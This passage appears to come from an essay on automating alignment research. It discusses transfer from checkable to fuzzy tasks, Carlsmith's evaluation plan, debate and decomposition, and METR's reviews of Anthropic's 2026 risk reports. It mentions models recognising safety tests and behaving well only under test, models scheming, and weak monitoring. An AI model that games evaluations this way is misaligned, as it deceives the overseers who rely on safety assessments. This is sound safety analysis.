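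This approach assumes that research ability is systematic in a broad sense, so that an agent with one research skill also has related ones. The 1988 argument was that nothing about networks guarantees systematicity, even for simple thoughts. Just as a punctate mind could think a thought but not its variants, an agent might find a flaw in a benchmark but miss the same flaw in a safety assessment.

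Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument covers only part of the problem. An agent that considers whether a model recognised a benchmark can also consider whether it recognised a safety audit. The reasoning has the same structure, so this is close to systematicity in their sense. But deciding how much to trust a model that has passed the audit has a different structure from anything the agent does to raise a benchmark score. A classical architecture would not guarantee that skill either, so the sceptic can't blame its absence on neural networks in particular. A developer who relies on the agent still has the same problem, whatever the cause.

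Some people expect that reinforcement learning on a growing range of checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones, and they can point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong.

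Better evidence would come from tasks that are hard to judge now but have an answer the tester knows. Carlsmith suggests that developers train a model on the easiest problems, test it on harder ones they can still evaluate, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems they can't evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code of a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, then checking whether the agents continue it as well as people did. They also suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, so that the expert's verdict can serve as the correct answer.

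To be convincing, such a test should use training that contains checkable tasks but not the kind of judgement being tested. Otherwise the agent may have practised that judgement. The agent would also have to succeed at several kinds of judgement, because performance can fall quickly when a task gets longer than those in training, as it did for Liang and colleagues' models.

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In TasteVal, Opus 5 seemed to do worse when the scoring was hidden, but the drop could be due to chance. In the two Anthropic trials, methods sometimes carried over to new data, but this is evidence about the methods rather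 than the models, and people judged what the results meant.

A test needs known answers, so it can only include tasks that somebody has already solved. Even with good results, developers would still have to assume that the unsolved tasks resemble the solved ones closely enough for the results to carry over.

Skill at checkable work is not guaranteed to transfer to uncheckable work in human researchers either. The physicists who believed in the aether were very good at the checkable parts of their subject, but they were wrong that light needed a medium to travel through. If we required a guarantee that one research skill brings the others, we could not trust people with alignment research.

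People have other advantages over AIs. Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, which is harder to get for an AI. Reviewers also have long experience with human mistakes. These advantages are matters of degree, and developers can partly measure them, for example by planting errors in human and AI research and comparing how many of the errors reviewers find in each.

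### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith gives the fullest optimistic reply. He accepts that some alignment research is very hard to evaluate, but argues that AI can help with this if developers automate the work in the right order. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up research** has a clear numerical measure, such as how well a model predicts text.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments or formal proof. Researchers ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts.
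- **Conceptual research** offers neither, at least not by the time someone needs the answer, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are examples.

The division is based on how people check an idea, regardless of how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions.

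Much of alignment research is normal science in this sense, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. It has some advantages over biology and physics, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and their experiments run at the speed of a computer. Many of these experiments also need less computing than research on making models more capable. He therefore expects this part to be comparatively easy to automate and is cautiously optimistic that it would be enough to build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances.

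Automated researchers could then run a very large number of experiments on evaluation itself. Carlsmith's suggestions include:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, choose people who fail to notice them, and see which kinds of AI help allow them to find the mistakes.
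- Run a simulated civilisation whose future is hard to predict, and test which methods help people judge forecasts about it.

People could also study the process that produces the research. Carlsmith compares this to judging an alibi. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent story partly because she doubts that the suspect could invent it. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, people could put more trust in an assessment they can't fully check if they had studied how the agent behaves in thousands of other situations, or could see from its internal activity that it was not trying to deceive them.

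This plan doesn't require AI to be good at conceptual research from the start. Carlsmith compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require its builders to do much physics themselves. He also notes that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because those problems also make many other kinds of work hard to automate.

The plan still depends on transfer, because a method that helps people judge string theory may not help them judge a safety case. But it makes transfer easier to test. Researchers can try one evaluation method in many fields, with many judges, and find out where it fails before anyone relies on it. That is much better than trusting each new judgement by an agent separately.

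### Decomposition and debate

One evaluation method Carlsmith has in mind is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. In decomposition, people and AI systems break a difficult question into smaller ones, answer those, and combine the answers. In a debate between two AI systems, one can point to the faulty step in the other's long argument, so the judge has to check only that step.

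The methods work better for some questions than others. A proof fails if any step fails, so a judge who finds one bad step can reject it. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the task split into many parts and AI systems debating them. The workers might not understand any of the parts. He adds that the aim is only to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, which should be substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research.

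Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some of the smaller questions still require judgement. For example, a judge may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to one that was not deliberately misaligned. Experts could disagree about this as much as about the whole assessment. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

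Combining the answers is the harder problem. In the example of the five tests, judges could examine each test separately and correctly conclude that it misses 20% of flaws, but an assessment that treated the tests as independent would still be wrong by a factor of about 300. Someone would have to ask whether the tests fail together, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to handle the answer. A debater could raise the question, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely the shared cause is, which is another fuzzy task.

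Among other proposals, Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence people have to assess. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new experiments designed to capture its findings. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone, and its accuracy would determine their score. People could study a few experiments more carefully than a thousand papers. But a good score would not show that the original conclusions were true, and the new experiments could still share an assumption.

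### Whether alignment is harder to automate than capabilities

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that alignment may be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Carlsmith accepts much of this. Capabilities research has more numerical measures and less conceptual work, and its mistakes are usually less dangerous. A company whose training run fails loses time and money but can try again, while a critical error in a safety case may leave no chance to do so.

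Carlsmith's worry about running out of time also applies here. By the time companies learn to evaluate research that is harder to measure, the models could be far more powerful and more likely to scheme.

The plan could still succeed despite this objection. Capabilities research also needs judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them, so progress there may help alignment research too. But the objection means that a company can't expect capabilities and alignment research to advance together by default. It would have to work on evaluation early, and perhaps slow its capabilities work until evaluation catches up.

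### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

People already have to judge real safety assessments, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show some of the difficulties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR disagreed with the argument but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. With only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to provide much evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

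A developer who trained an automated researcher by rewarding correct conclusions would have given this report full marks. Rewarding sound reasoning takes much longer, because someone has to examine how the evidence supports the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more explicit structure. It uses eight main claims to assess the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it. They concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and the results of an alignment assessment. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

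Four moderately strong reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they are at least partly independent. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, that could make both the experience with earlier models and the current assessment misleading. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is a useful experiment but weak independent evidence about other Claude models.

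In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

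Their agreement is not fully independent of Anthropic's own judgement, because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Later reviewers had more access but still found the evidence hard to interpret. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

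These reviews show that people can find serious faults in a safety assessment, including faults that readers couldn't detect from its conclusion alone. They don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. They also give little evidence that human experts already have a reliable method that agents could learn by imitation.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve, and an AI good enough to take over alignment research may also be able to do serious harm. Developers will then need evidence that it is aligned, and METR found that part of Anthropic's case inadequate.
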